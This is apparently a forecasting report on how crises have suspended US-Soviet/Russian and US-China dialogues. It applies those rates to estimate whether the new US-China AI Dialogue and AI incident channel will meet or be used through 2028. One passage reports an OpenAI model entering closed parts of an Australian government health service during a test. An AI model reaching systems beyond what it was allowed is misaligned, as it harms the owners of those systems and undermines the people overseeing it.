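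When each crisis counts once, the average crisis led to the suspension of 53 percent of US-China channels. Multiplying this share by the rate of 0.19 crises a year gives a US-China channel a yearly suspension risk of about 10 percent, or roughly 40 percent over five years. Given the uncertainty in both numbers, the yearly risk could be about 3 to 20 percent. For US-Russian channels, the yearly risk is about 4 percent, based on four crises in the 47 years since the invasion of Afghanistan and an average suspended share of 43 percent. These figures exclude changes of government, which a forecaster has to add in the years when they fall due.

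Three dialogues between the American and Chinese militaries provide a check on the 10 percent figure. The MMCA, the DPCT and the Consultative Talks were open for a combined total of about 59 years, if the DPCT continued through the years with no available record. Crises suspended them six times, or about once every ten years of operation.

The threshold for a crisis has little effect on the result if the number of crises per year and the share that suspended a channel both use the same one. *Modeling U.S. Attitudes Toward China via an Event-Steered Multi-Agent Simulator*, a 2026 study of American opinion, lists 258 significant events in US-China relations from 2021 to 2025, including summits as well as sanctions, with 90 of them in 2025. Counting all the hostile ones as crises would raise the number per year many times over, but the share that suspended a channel would fall almost in proportion.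 Combining the frequency of minor quarrels with the damage done by major ones would overstate the result.

### Stricter and looser counts

A stricter coder would count a meeting held more than three months late as a suspension, which adds three military rows from 2008 and 2010. They might also include the New START notifications, which stopped just outside the twelve-month limit, and the two missile negotiations of 1983. With these changes, suspensions rise to 36 of 54, or 67 percent, with a range of 54 to 78 percent. Restoring the three pairs in which the crisis concerned the channel's own subject leaves the rate at 67 percent.

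A looser definition counts a channel as suspended only if a government ended it or its officials and experts had no known contact for a year. Most of the science agreements then count as continued, because their specialists kept meeting. So do channels that resumed within the year, such as the climate envoys' talks. The suspension rate falls to 17 of 54, or 31 percent, with a range of 20 to 45 percent. It falls further, to 28 percent, if the science agreements also count as open when the Polish and airliner crises began.

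Changing which channels are counted matters less. Dropping counternarcotics, which was already idle in 2022, lowers the suspension rate from 56 to 55 percent. Adding the leaders' hotline to Moscow and the defence line to Beijing, which together stayed connected through nine crises, lowers it to 48 percent. The definition of a suspension can move the rate by about 25 points in one direction or 10 in the other, roughly as much as the statistical uncertainty.

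### Missing channels and badly chosen shocks

Some channels ended without leaving enough evidence to enter the table. In 1994 the US defense secretary, William Perry, and a Chinese general set up a Joint Defense Conversion Commission to help military industries switch to civilian work. Kan records that Congress feared the commission was helping Chinese military companies, and that Perry closed it in July 1996, four months after the Taiwan missile crisis. Congress had objected before the missile launches began, so the crisis probably did not cause the closure. The commission is documented mainly because Congress demanded reports on it and ordered an audit. A body that attracted no such attention could have ended without leaving any record.

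Even careful databases miss this kind of failure. Gray describes the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic bloc that went dormant four months after its founding in 1988 and did not meet in full for eighteen years. One widely used dataset records it as existing throughout.

Channels that survived quietly are also missing, and the mapping group shows how easily that happens. The two omissions bias the rate in opposite directions. Adding ten missed channels would raise the rate from 56 to 63 percent if all had been suspended, or lower it to 47 percent if all had continued.

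Talks may also stall long before anyone announces a suspension. China halted the nuclear consultation in July 2024, but a White House official had already urged Beijing in January to respond, according to The Citizen's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales*. A coder who relies on the announcement would date the break too late and attribute it entirely to the arms sales. The 2017 cyber dialogue ended without any announcement, so a search for news of suspensions would miss it.

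The choice of shocks is the most serious source of bias, because people remember the crises that disrupted a dialogue. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how much selecting cases by their outcome can distort a conclusion. Scholars had studied a few fast-growing economies, including Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, found that all of them repressed or controlled their trade unions, and concluded that repression helped growth. When she scored a much larger group of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, the relationship disappeared.

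Counting only the crises that suspended at least one channel would exclude the airliner, the Taiwan crisis, the 2010 arms sales and the hacking charges, and would raise the suspension rate from 56 to 68 percent. The list of thirteen includes these four, but it is probably still somewhat biased toward crises that suspended channels. It includes the arms sales of 2008 and 2010, to which China reacted strongly, but omits several packages that Washington approved between November 2023 and July 2024, which the Arms Control Association's *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* mentions. Adding every arms sale would lower the suspension rate and raise the number of shocks per year.

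It would be better to choose the shocks by a rule fixed before looking at the channels. Two studies from 2025 score events between pairs of countries on a common scale from conflict to cooperation. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) covers US-China relations in 2001, when an acute crisis in the spring gave way to counterterrorism cooperation after September 11, which it scores at +6.0. A forecaster could count every event below some negative score as a shock. The scores would need cleaning first, because they also cover diplomacy itself. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) lists nine US-Soviet events for 1972, including the environment agreement, at +6.5. If founding a channel raises the score, suspending one may lower it, and the rule would then select cases because a channel had stopped.

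## What makes a channel more or less likely to survive

In an average crisis, governments suspended about half of the channels that the crisis tested. The simplest way to check whether a particular channel's risk is higher or lower is to split the 54 channel-shock pairs by a feature, such as a treaty duty to meet, and compare how often governments suspended channels with and without it.

Comparing channels by their features can mislead because those features often occur together. Most channels that a treaty required to meet dealt with nuclear weapons or warships, and most linked Washington with Moscow, so the subject or the partner could explain their record just as well as the treaty could. Comparing channels within the same crisis removes part of the problem.

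### Agreements that fix the meetings

In 17 of the 54 pairs, the channel rested on an agreement that set out when the two sides had to meet or send a message. For example, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) requires a yearly review, according to a Federation of American Scientists summary. The other channels in this group are the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), the two nuclear treaty commissions and the missile notifications. Governments suspended the channel in 5 of these 17 pairs (29 percent), compared with 25 of the other 37 (68 percent).

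Nine crises hit channels with a fixed duty and channels without one at the same time. With each crisis weighted equally, governments suspended 31 percent of the channels with a fixed duty and 62 percent of the others. They suspended channels with a duty at a lower rate in five crises, at the same rate in three, and at a slightly higher rate in one, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

The result depends on what counts as a duty to meet. The US-Soviet science agreements also had joint committees with regular meetings, but the environment agreement required those meetings only "normally". If we count all the science agreements as having this duty, the suspension rate for channels with a duty rises to 52 percent, and the rate for the rest falls to 61 percent. Officials at the time did treat the two kinds of agreement differently. The Carter administration postponed the science committees in January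 1980, but three months later its Pentagon officials accepted that postponing the naval review might let Moscow claim a breach.

A duty to meet has protected channels less well in recent years. Since 2014, governments have suspended four of the five meeting channels that had one, while all three sets of missile messages continued for at least a year after the shock. The evidence that an explicit duty helps channels survive is still stronger than the evidence for any other feature.

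### Who runs the channel

Winkler's history of INCSEA argues that the agreement lasted partly because naval attachés rather than diplomats handled complaints, according to Khabarhub's review of the book, *Incidents at Sea*. For example, at the 1988 INCSEA review, after Soviet ships had rammed two American warships off Crimea, a Soviet admiral complained that such American passages were needlessly provocative. The American delegate, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that the United States back off.

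The suspension rates give this argument little support. Among the military channels, governments suspended 5 of the 11 pairs in which commanders or technical agencies ran the talks, and 4 of the 7 in which defence policy officials ran them. One more suspension in the first group would almost close the gap. Diplomats and arms control officials ran most of the nuclear channels, which had the best record, with 2 suspensions in 12. Law enforcement agencies ran four of the eight channels that China stopped in August 2022.

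The evidence that operator control helps a channel survive is weak, because subject matter and the Chinese system are both confounding factors. Finkelstein (2010), in *The Military Dimensions of U.S.–China Security Cooperation*, observed that China's army, navy and air force appeared to have no authority of their own to run programmes with foreign militaries. American regional commands had far more freedom. So even when admirals lead both delegations to the MMCA talks, only the American ones have much say over whether the talks go ahead.

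### Danger that both sides face

The Soviet government welcomed the naval talks of the early 1970s, apparently because it feared that its inexperienced young officers might start a confrontation between the superpowers. Both navies therefore had something to lose from an accident. If INCSEA and all the nuclear channels count as dealing with a danger both sides shared about equally, governments suspended 4 of the 17 pairs in that group (24 percent), compared with 26 of the other 37 (70 percent).

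Governments suspended channels that dealt with an equal danger slightly less often than channels with a duty to meet, but 13 of the 17 pairs in each group are the same. The eight pairs that differ are too few to tell which feature matters. In four of them, the MMCA had a duty to meet but the danger was not equal, because the encounters take place off China's coast. Governments suspended two of those. In the other four, arms negotiators and stability officials discussed an equal danger without a duty to meet, and governments suspended one.

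The INCSEA reviews stopped after both 2014 and 2022, even though Russian and American ships could still collide. The evidence that shared danger alone keeps a channel going is therefore weak.

### Gaining by stopping a channel

Between 1989 and 2010, Washington or Beijing suspended or curtailed military relations at least six times, by Finkelstein's count. He believed both governments thought they lost almost nothing by doing this, because the two militaries had no joint project that either would miss. Some analysts considered the practice useful because each side could show its anger over defence matters without damaging trade or diplomacy. Others replied that it would make it harder for the two militaries to cooperate when both needed to, and that it worried other countries in the region.

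Because talks are easy to suspend, the side that wants them less also has leverage. Kan notes that the Chinese military could benefit again by choosing when to "resume" them. She suggests, as one option, that Washington make fewer eager requests for meetings. In the combined table, China initiated 11 of the 13 suspensions of US-China channels, and the United States initiated at least 14 of the 17 suspensions of channels with Moscow.

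These figures fit the idea that the side less interested in a channel is the one that suspends it, but they cannot prove it. Often the best evidence that a government cares little about a channel is that it suspended it, so a suspension rate based on that judgement would be circular. No fair comparison is available, and only individual cases support the idea that low interest raises the risk of suspension.

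The motive may also shorten breaks, because a government that has closed a channel can no longer threaten to close it. Suspended US-China channels returned much sooner than those between Washington and Moscow. But the wars in Afghanistan and Ukraine went on for years, whereas Pelosi left Taiwan within a day, which could explain much of the gap.

### Channels created at summits

Summits help negotiators finish agreements. According to the U.S. Naval Institute essay, Herbert Okun, deputy leader of the American delegation in the naval talks, concluded that a deal was certain when he heard that President Nixon would travel to Moscow in 1972. He reasoned that leaders want agreements to sign.

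There is no evidence that channels with summit origins are more or less likely to survive. In 30 pairs, all between Washington and Moscow, the channel came out of a summit or an agreement that leaders concluded at one. Governments suspended the channel in 17 of these pairs (57 percent), compared with 13 of the other 24 (54 percent). Without the science agreements, the summit group's rate falls to 38 percent, so the comparison mostly reflects what the channels were about. Some US-China channels, including the MMCA, also owed something to summits, but counting them in the summit group would change the figures little.

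### Closeness to the quarrel

Only three pairs in the tables involve an active channel and a crisis over its own subject. Governments suspended the channel in two of them, but three pairs are too few to compare with 30 of 54. Results were also mixed in the wider set of disputes over cyber security, warships and arms control.

Finkelstein found that breaks in US-China military ties had followed defence disputes, military incidents or trouble over Taiwan, with the possible exception of June 1989, and that the rest of the relationship had carried on. In 2010 he could not imagine either government suspending political or economic contacts over a disagreement. But in 2022 China stopped cooperating with the US on climate, crime and migration in response to a visit to Taiwan.

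The combined table is evidence against his account. Nearly every crisis in it involved armed force or Taiwan, yet governments suspended 18 of 22 civilian pairs (82 percent) and only 12 of 32 military and nuclear ones (38 percent). Two decisions, Washington's in 1980 and Beijing's in 2022, account for 15 of the 18 civilian suspensions. In the other crises, governments suspended three of six civilian pairs. Having a subject far from the dispute has not reliably protected a dialogue, and the evidence that closeness to the dispute has a separate effect is weak.

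### Changes of government

When new US administrations took over in 2017 and 2025, both climate groups stopped meeting, but only one of the other four channels did.

Two more channels, the nuclear commission and the INCSEA review, survived the arrival of the Reagan administration in 1981. With both included, one of six non-climate channels stopped. But historians recorded these two cases because the meetings survived, so including them probably makes the survival rate look too high.

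A new administration may also react more harshly to a crisis in its first months, when its officials have not yet committed themselves to the old contacts. Kan records that after the EP-3 collision, Donald Rumsfeld ruled out visits to China by American ships and aircraft, telling reporters that "it really wasn't business as usual". This is only one case, and the detention of the crew would have angered any defence secretary. Overall, the evidence about changes of government is weak, though it clearly matters how both parties regard the subject of a dialogue.

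### The dispute over the purpose of military contact

American officials have long wanted Beijing to stop switching military contact on and off. In January 2011 Michael Schiffer, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, said that such contact should be neither a "reward or favor" nor a "punishment or a penalty". He wanted it to remain part of the wider relationship but to continue whatever the state of that relationship.

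In a 1999 study of Chinese views of the military exchanges, David Finkelstein and John Unangst of CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, called the two countries' approaches "diametrically opposed", according to Kan. The Americans began with modest activities among lower-ranking officers and hoped that these would build understanding and eventually agreement on larger questions. The Chinese wanted that agreement before they allowed specific activities, because their leaders saw the relationship as a political undertaking.

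Finkelstein later noticed the difference even in the planning of visits, where Chinese delegations cared about whom they would meet and American delegations cared about what they would see. Chinese officers also considered their military the weaker of the two and saw little sense in exposing its strengths and gaps. In 2011, Chen Zhou, a researcher at China's Academy of Military Science, said that Western militaries expected openness to produce trust, while the Chinese military needed trust before it could be open.

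The record since then favours the Chinese view that military contacts depend on the wider relationship. Military relations recovered after the presidential summits of 1997 and 1998, and again after the Woodside summit in 2023. Kurt Campbell, who had handled Asia policy at the Pentagon in the 1990s, also argued in 2005 that security ties can only follow broader ties. Hooper (2006), in *Going Nowhere Slowly*, concluded that military engagement from 1994 to 2001 had failed to meet its stated objectives and had little or no influence on the Chinese policies that worried Washington.

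The United States did not live up to its own principle either. It suspended the contacts in 1989 and restricted them in 2001, and Finkelstein found that both governments had used the relationship to show displeasure.

Some meetings went ahead without full trust, however. The United States and China signed the MMCA less than two years after the Taiwan missile crisis, with no agreement on Taiwan or on American surveillance flights. Talks also went ahead in late 2010, during a suspension China had announced that January. Contact seems to require a political decision by China's leaders, which they can make without trusting the United States.

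If so, the wording of an agreement should matter less with Beijing than with Moscow, and the suspension rates are consistent with that. Between Washington and Moscow, governments suspended the channel in 3 of 13 pairs with a fixed duty to meet or send messages (23 percent) and in 14 of 20 without one (70 percent). Between Washington and Beijing, they did so in 2 of 4 pairs with such a duty (50 percent) and 11 of 17 without one (65 percent). The four US-China pairs with a duty all come from the MMCA, so the contrast is only suggestive.

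### Evidence from international organisations

Researchers have much larger samples of international organisations than of two-country talks. In *What kills international organisations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) examined 561 organisations created between 1815 and 2006, each with a written charter, at least three member states and its own administrative staff. By 2016, 216 of them (39 percent) had ceased to exist. She counted an organisation as dead if its treaty expired, its members dissolved it, another body replaced or absorbed it, or it fell into disuse, usually for ten years or more.

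Her main finding is that shocks such as wars and economic depressions are a leading immediate cause of death among organisations. Between 18 and 35 percent of existing organisations died per decade in periods of upheaval, compared with 0 to 19 percent in calmer periods. Young organisations and those with few members and weak central structures were the most vulnerable. Between 1939 and 1949, 55 percent of organisations less than ten years old died.

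In the combined table, governments did not suspend young channels more often than older ones. They suspended the channel in seven of the 14 pairs where it was less than five years old (50 percent), and in 23 of the other 40 (58 percent). Young channels may still be harder to bring back once suspended.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also found that technical bodies survived better than others, especially during the world wars. Between 1939 and 1949, 16 percent of technical organisations ceased to exist, compared with 38 percent of the rest. She suggests that many technical bodies, such as those that set standards for weights or postal services, meet needs that continue in wartime. The American and Soviet governments could do without exchange visits between their scientists, and they suspended most of those channels. The missile launch notices are more like her technical bodies because both militaries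 need them every time they test.

These results are hard to apply to two-country talks, mainly because such talks have only two members. An organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members withdraws, according to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly*, and many leading regional powers later return, often after reforms. When one country leaves a two-country channel, half the membership is gone and the other country has nobody to meet. Working groups of officials are also very different from major organisations. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (2022) identifies only 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, and finds that they die at considerably lower rates than minor ones.

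"Death" also means different things in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data and the combined table. She counts a body as dead when a successor replaces it, whereas a channel that returns under a new name counts as revived in the combined table. Her data would also miss breaks of a year or two, the most common event in the talks.

Gray's 2018 study of "zombie" organisations addresses hollowing out more directly. It covered 70 organisations that promoted free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013 and had an average life of 19 years. Gray classed 38 percent as zombies, meaning that they were still active but their members traded less than a standard model would predict from the size of their economies and the distance between them. That figure therefore depends partly on a trade benchmark, and no comparable benchmark exists for talks on ship collisions.

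Gray's earlier work linked vitality to talented staff and to secretariats with the freedom to make policy, which is little help in forecasting two-country talks. Her later method, in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026), is easier to transfer. She recommends comparing a body's meetings and output with its own earlier pattern, then placing it in one of four categories: life, stagnation, change or decline.

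She also cautions that stagnation can be useful, because a dormant body keeps its legal authority and institutional memory at low cost. The organisation that administered the Marshall Plan in Europe lost its main purpose in the 1950s but kept meeting, and its members turned it into today's OECD in 1961. The US-Soviet environment agreement similarly recovered after its committee had stopped meeting for years. Forecasters therefore have more reason to expect a revival from a dormant channel than from one whose agreement has lapsed.

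### Adjusting a forecast

The table starts from a suspension rate of about 50 percent per crisis and gives a suggested adjustment for each feature. The adjustments are judgements, because thirteen crises are too few to calculate the effects of so many overlapping features. For the same reason, the largest adjustment is about half the gap observed within crises. A duty to meet and a shared danger usually occur together, so a forecaster should count only the larger of those two adjustments. The rates for a change of government come from applying the Jeffreys method to one stoppage in four cases and two in two.

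| Feature | Suspended with it | Suspended without it | Main confounding factor | Evidence | Change to the 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit duty to meet or send messages | 29% | 68% | Nuclear and naval subjects | Strong with Moscow, weak with Beijing | −15 points with Moscow, −5 with Beijing |
| Commanders or technical agencies in charge (military channels) | 45% | 57% | Central control in China | Weak | None |
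| Danger shared equally | 24% | 70% | Duty to meet | Weak on its own | −5 points |
| One side wants the channel more | No fair rate | No fair rate | Length of the crisis | Weak | +5 points, but a shorter break |
| Created at a summit | 57% | 54% | US-Soviet science agreements | Absent | None |
| Crisis over the channel's own subject | 2 of 3 | 56% | Whether agreed rules exist | Weak | +5 points if no agreed rules exist |
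| Less than five years old | 50% | 58% | Mix of subjects | Absent | None |
| Change of government | 3 of 6 stopped | Not comparable | Party division over climate | Weak | Separate rate: about 30% if both US parties support the subject, 80% if they are divided |

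## Forecasting the US-China AI channels

The suspension rate of about 50 percent per crisis comes from channels that were already working. By early December 2026 the AI Dialogue had held one known round, and neither government had said who staffed the AI incident channel. New channels often lapse without any crisis, so a forecast for these two must allow for neglect as well as political shocks. With both risks included, the Dialogue has about a 44 percent chance of meeting at least twice in 2027, compared with 48 percent if there were no risk of a crisis.

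### From Geneva to New York

At the Woodside summit in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to begin official talks on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called this a modest result, noting that the Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one and listed AI alongside drug control as a field for cooperation. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the only round held under Biden. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that the meeting failed to deliver meaningful progress.

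The two presidents still reached an agreement on AI without a second round of talks, affirming in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Having a summit to prepare for probably helped the negotiators more than a regular series of talks would have.

According to a chronology from Fudan University in Shanghai, a second round of the Geneva talks was planned but did not go ahead after Donald Trump returned to the White House. No date for that round is known, so the tally for changes of government excludes the Geneva talks. Including them would raise the number of channels that stopped from three of six to four of seven.

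Interest in AI cooperation continued after the talks ended. When Xi met Trump in October 2025, he named AI as one of the fields in which the two countries could work together (Fortune, 2025). Private experts also kept meeting. According to CISS (2025), more than 30 people, including the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, gathered in Dubai that November to work through cases of "loss of control" over AI systems.

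Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart official AI talks. China's foreign ministry announced the decision on 19 May. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that Washington at first issued no similar statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed the decision in interviews, telling CNBC that the Americans could hold talks because "we are in the lead" (*U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026).

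ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) suggests that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with strong hacking skills, alarmed officials in Washington enough to change their minds and open the talks.

Preparations for the talks took four months. In July Quartz (2026) reported that Bessent would lead the American side, that Beijing had not yet decided which ministries to send, and that it wanted technical rather than political talks. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, then discussed AI along with trade in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, in the first official round in 28 months. According to Stan, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

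Both governments presented the Dialogue as new. The White House said that they had "established" it, and China's commerce ministry called the New York session their first dialogue on AI within the trade consultations. It therefore counts as a new channel, rather than a revival of the Geneva channel, under the rule on successors.

### What the presidents agreed

Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later produced the Dialogue and the incident channel. Trump said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry took nearly the opposite view of the dialogue's wider purpose. On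 28 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, stressed the United Nations' central role in governing AI and described the talks with Washington as part of building a stable relationship, Xinhua reported.

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said the Dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the Shenzhen summit would advance it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more cautious the same day. He said officials had talked at a technical level and heard each other's views, but "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

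The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to other forces. Xinhua's account is much less specific. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, and does not mention military operations. Until Beijing confirms the American version, a forecaster should treat the military agreement as one side's description of a conversation.

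### The round due in November

As of 5 December 2026, there is no public record of a separate November round of the AI Dialogue. According to EconoTimes, the governments had still not announced a date on 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit. The Chinese report of the summit mentions neither a round of the Dialogue nor the incident channel.

Whether the two sides missed their deadline depends partly on translation. The White House promised that the next "exchange" would take place by November, while Xinhua's English report described a "round" in November. Bessent was in Shenzhen and the presidents talked about AI, which could loosely count as an exchange, but it was not a round in the ordinary sense, with two delegations and an agenda.

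Officials might also have met quietly, but most likely no AI round took place. Beijing has publicised other meetings. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that China's commerce ministry announced within a week that the new Board of Trade, which handles tariff cuts, had met by video on 13 November. Beijing could easily have announced an AI round in the same way.

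The round is late but not yet missed, because the coding rules count a dialogue as continued if it meets within six months of the due date, in this case by 31 May 2027. No political shock explains the delay. On 16 November the US Commerce Department did further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, but the presidents still met three days later.

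### Who would answer the incident channel

Neither government has said who staffs the incident channel. It is also unknown whether the channel is a telephone line, an email address or a list of names, and whether it works yet.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) names nine US agencies or groups of agencies that help oversee advanced AI, from the Treasury to the National Security Agency. It finds that none clearly controls model testing, release decisions or talks with other governments about the models' risks. China divides the work among at least as many bodies, including the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the police and the military. An alert about a runaway Chinese model could come from any of them.

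The State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center could handle urgent questions about AI incidents with China. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to send questions about serious cyber incidents through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The White House cited the centres' round-the-clock staff, at the State Department in Washington and the defence ministry in Moscow. China would need an office with similar hours and the authority to reply without waiting for the Communist Party's leaders. After the EP-3 collision in 2001, nobody on the Chinese side had that authority, and the American ambassador waited twelve hours for a reply.

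Companies will often be the first to notice an AI incident, a difficulty the older lines did not have. EconoTimes reported that an OpenAI model entered closed parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal test in June 2026. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, the company would have to tell Washington before Washington could tell Beijing. The line would therefore need both staff and a requirement that companies report incidents to it.

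### Questions that can be settled

A usable forecasting question includes a date, an observable event and the evidence that will settle the answer. "Will the AI Dialogue survive?" is too vague, because two people could agree on what happened and still disagree about the answer.

| Question | What settles it as yes |
|---|---|
| Late round: does the Dialogue meet by 31 May 2027? | Either government announces a dated meeting held after 5 December 2026 |
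| Two rounds: does it meet at least twice in 2027? | Two such meetings, at least 30 days apart |
| Line tested: does the incident channel work by the end of 2027? | Either government reports a test or says that the line is operating |
| Line used: does it carry a real warning by the end of 2027? | Either government confirms a message about an actual incident |
| Later round: does the Dialogue meet in 2028? | One dated meeting in that year |
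| After the handover: does it meet in the new president's first year? | A meeting of the Dialogue or a named successor between 20 January 2029 and 20 January 2030 |

A "meeting" here is a session between officials of both governments, in person or by video, with AI as its announced subject. A session within trade talks counts, because the New York round was one. Conversations between presidents and private dialogues with officials in the audience do not count. Talks under another label, such as "super intelligence", do. If no public evidence of a meeting appears within 60 days of a deadline, the answer is no.

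The result can depend on what counts as a round. If conversations between leaders counted, there would probably be two rounds in 2027 alone, because Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and planned a fourth meeting in Miami in December. If sessions within trade talks did not count, even the New York round would be excluded.

The rule on silence matters most for the incident channel because governments can test a line without telling the public. The question therefore covers only publicly known tests, which are less likely than tests overall.

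### Choosing the reference class

Different parts of the forecast need different reference classes. The Geneva talks are the closest precedent, but they are a single case. The widest class includes all 54 channel-shock pairs, which mixes the AI talks with Soviet farm exchanges and missile notifications.

The best reference class for the frequency of crises is US-China relations since 1989, with about 0.19 crises a year. The chance that a crisis suspends a channel is better estimated from all the country pairs, because crises stopped US-Chinese and US-Russian channels at similar rates and the larger class gives a steadier figure. Only the US-Chinese cases are suitable for estimating how long a suspension lasts, because ten of eleven revived within two years, compared with two of fifteen with Moscow.

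None of these reference classes measures how often channels lapse from neglect. Every channel in the 54 pairs was active when its crisis began, so that class leaves out bodies that met once and then lapsed. If crises were the only risk, a US-China channel would have about a 90 percent chance of getting through a year without suspension. Using that figure for the AI Dialogue would greatly overstate its chance of surviving.

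The case histories include eight civilian or nuclear bodies that the United States and China set up between 2013 and 2024. These are a better reference class for estimating the risk that the AI channels will lapse through neglect, because each was new, official and based on a political statement rather than a treaty.

| Body | First met | Second meeting within a year | Active two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
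| Climate Change Working Group | July 2013 | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber working group | July 2013 | Yes | No |
| Ministerial cybercrime dialogue | Dec 2015 | Yes | Yes, renamed |
| Senior Experts Group on cyber rules | May 2016 | No | No |
| Arms control consultation | Nov 2023 | No | No |
| Counternarcotics Working Group | Jan 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Climate group announced in 2021 | May 2024 | Yes | No |
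| Geneva AI talks | May 2024 | No | No |

Five of the eight met again within a year (63 percent, with a range of 29 to 88 percent), and three were still active after two years. The class is small, and it probably overstates how well new bodies last because one that never met would have left little trace. Crises or changes of government explain some of the failures. China stopped the cyber working group over the hacking charges and the arms control consultation over arms sales to Taiwan, and Trump's return ended the climate group. But the Senior Experts Group missed its second meeting while Barack Obama was still president, and the Geneva talks went eight months without another round under Biden.

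### The chance of two rounds in 2027

The forecast covers three scenarios: no crisis, a crisis that does not interrupt the Dialogue, and a crisis that suspends it. Each scenario has its own probability of two rounds.

The period from 5 December 2026 to the end of 2027 lasts 1.07 years. At 0.19 crises a year, the chance of no crisis in that time is *e* raised to the power −(0.19 × 1.07), or 82 percent. This usual rate seems reasonable, although unusually warm relations in November 2026 and Xinhua's report that Trump told Xi the United States does not support Taiwan independence might justify a lower one. The White House doesn't control every cause of a crisis. Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the House caused one, and Trump's party lost heavily in the 2026 midterm elections.

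If there is no crisis, the Dialogue must first meet once. Excluding the arms control consultation, which a dispute over Taiwan stopped, five of the seven remaining bodies (71 percent) held a second meeting within a year. The figure for the AI Dialogue may be somewhat higher because its American leader also runs the trade talks, which had reached their eighth round by September. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, which gives Bessent and He another reason to meet. The missing November round suggests a lower figure. Weighing these factors together gives an estimate of 80 percent.

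After one round, the chance of another in the same year is harder to judge. Only the ministerial cybercrime dialogue is known to have held three meetings in its first year or so. Politics interrupted two of the others, and this path assumes no such interruption. If the chance of another round is 60 percent, the chance of two rounds is 0.80 × 0.60, or 48 percent.

If a crisis comes, the starting estimate is a 50 percent chance that the Dialogue is suspended. Both countries face some of the same dangers from AI, which lowers the chance by five percentage points. They have no agreed rules on AI, which raises it by five points if the crisis is about AI itself. The agreement sets no schedule beyond its first date, so the estimate includes no reduction for an obligation to meet.

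| Path | Chance of the path | Chance of two rounds on it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 82% | 48% | 39% |
| Crisis, talks continue | 9% | 42% | 4% |
| Crisis, talks suspended | 9% | 10% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | | 44% |

The 10 percent on the last path is the chance that the two rounds take place before the crisis, or that the talks resume quickly enough to fit them in. Most suspended US-China channels took eight months or more to resume, though the climate envoys met again three months after Pelosi's visit.

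Setting every input at a pessimistic value (0.37 crises a year, a 75 percent chance of suspension and a 27 percent chance of two rounds in a quiet year) gives 21 percent, while optimistic values give 66 percent. The chance of two rounds in a quiet year affects the result most and has the weakest evidence. Watching how the two governments schedule meetings is therefore more useful for improving the estimate than tracking the likelihood of a clash over Taiwan.

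### The other five questions

The AI Dialogue has about eight months between the New York round and the end of May. Four of the eight new bodies met again within eight months of their first meeting. The Miami summit and the end of the tariff truce both fall within the AI Dialogue's eight months, so 65 percent is a fair estimate for a late round.

If a round takes place by the end of May, the chance of two rounds in 2027 should rise to about 60 percent, and if none does, it should fall to about 15 percent. Given a 65 percent chance of a round by then, these figures are consistent with today's estimate of 44 percent (0.65 × 60 + 0.35 × 15 is about 44).

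The same three paths give a 64 percent chance of a round in 2028. Two years allow more time to recover from a crisis, but the higher risk of one partly offsets that benefit. The record of the new bodies suggests a lower chance, since three of eight (38 percent) were active after two years. However, changes of president helped to end some of the others, and no handover is due before January 2029. The forecast is therefore closer to the first figure, at about 55 percent.

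Older US-China hotlines give some idea of how soon the AI incident channel might come into use. An American admiral used the defence link three months after the two militaries agreed on it in 2008. A cybercrime hotline was ready by December 2016, fifteen months after the presidents' agreement on hacking. The leaders' hotline of 1998 has apparently never carried a call. The AI incident channel has no announced staff or threshold for use, and a test might stay secret, so the chance of a publicly confirmed test by the end of 2027 is about 30 percent.

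A confirmed warning about a real incident is much less likely, because four things have to happen. The line has to be working, an incident serious enough to report has to occur, the government concerned has to choose to report it, and somebody has to make that public. If each has an even chance and they are independent, the probability of all four is 0.5^4, or about 6 percent. These are guesses, but even at 70 percent each, the probability would be only 24 percent.

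| Question | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Late round by 31 May 2027 | 65% | 40–80% |
| Two rounds in 2027 | 44% | 21–66% |
| Incident line tested by end of 2027 | 30% | 10–50% |
| Incident line used by end of 2027 | 6% | 1–24% |
| Round in 2028 | 55% | 30–75% |
| Round in the new president's first year | 40% | 20–60% |

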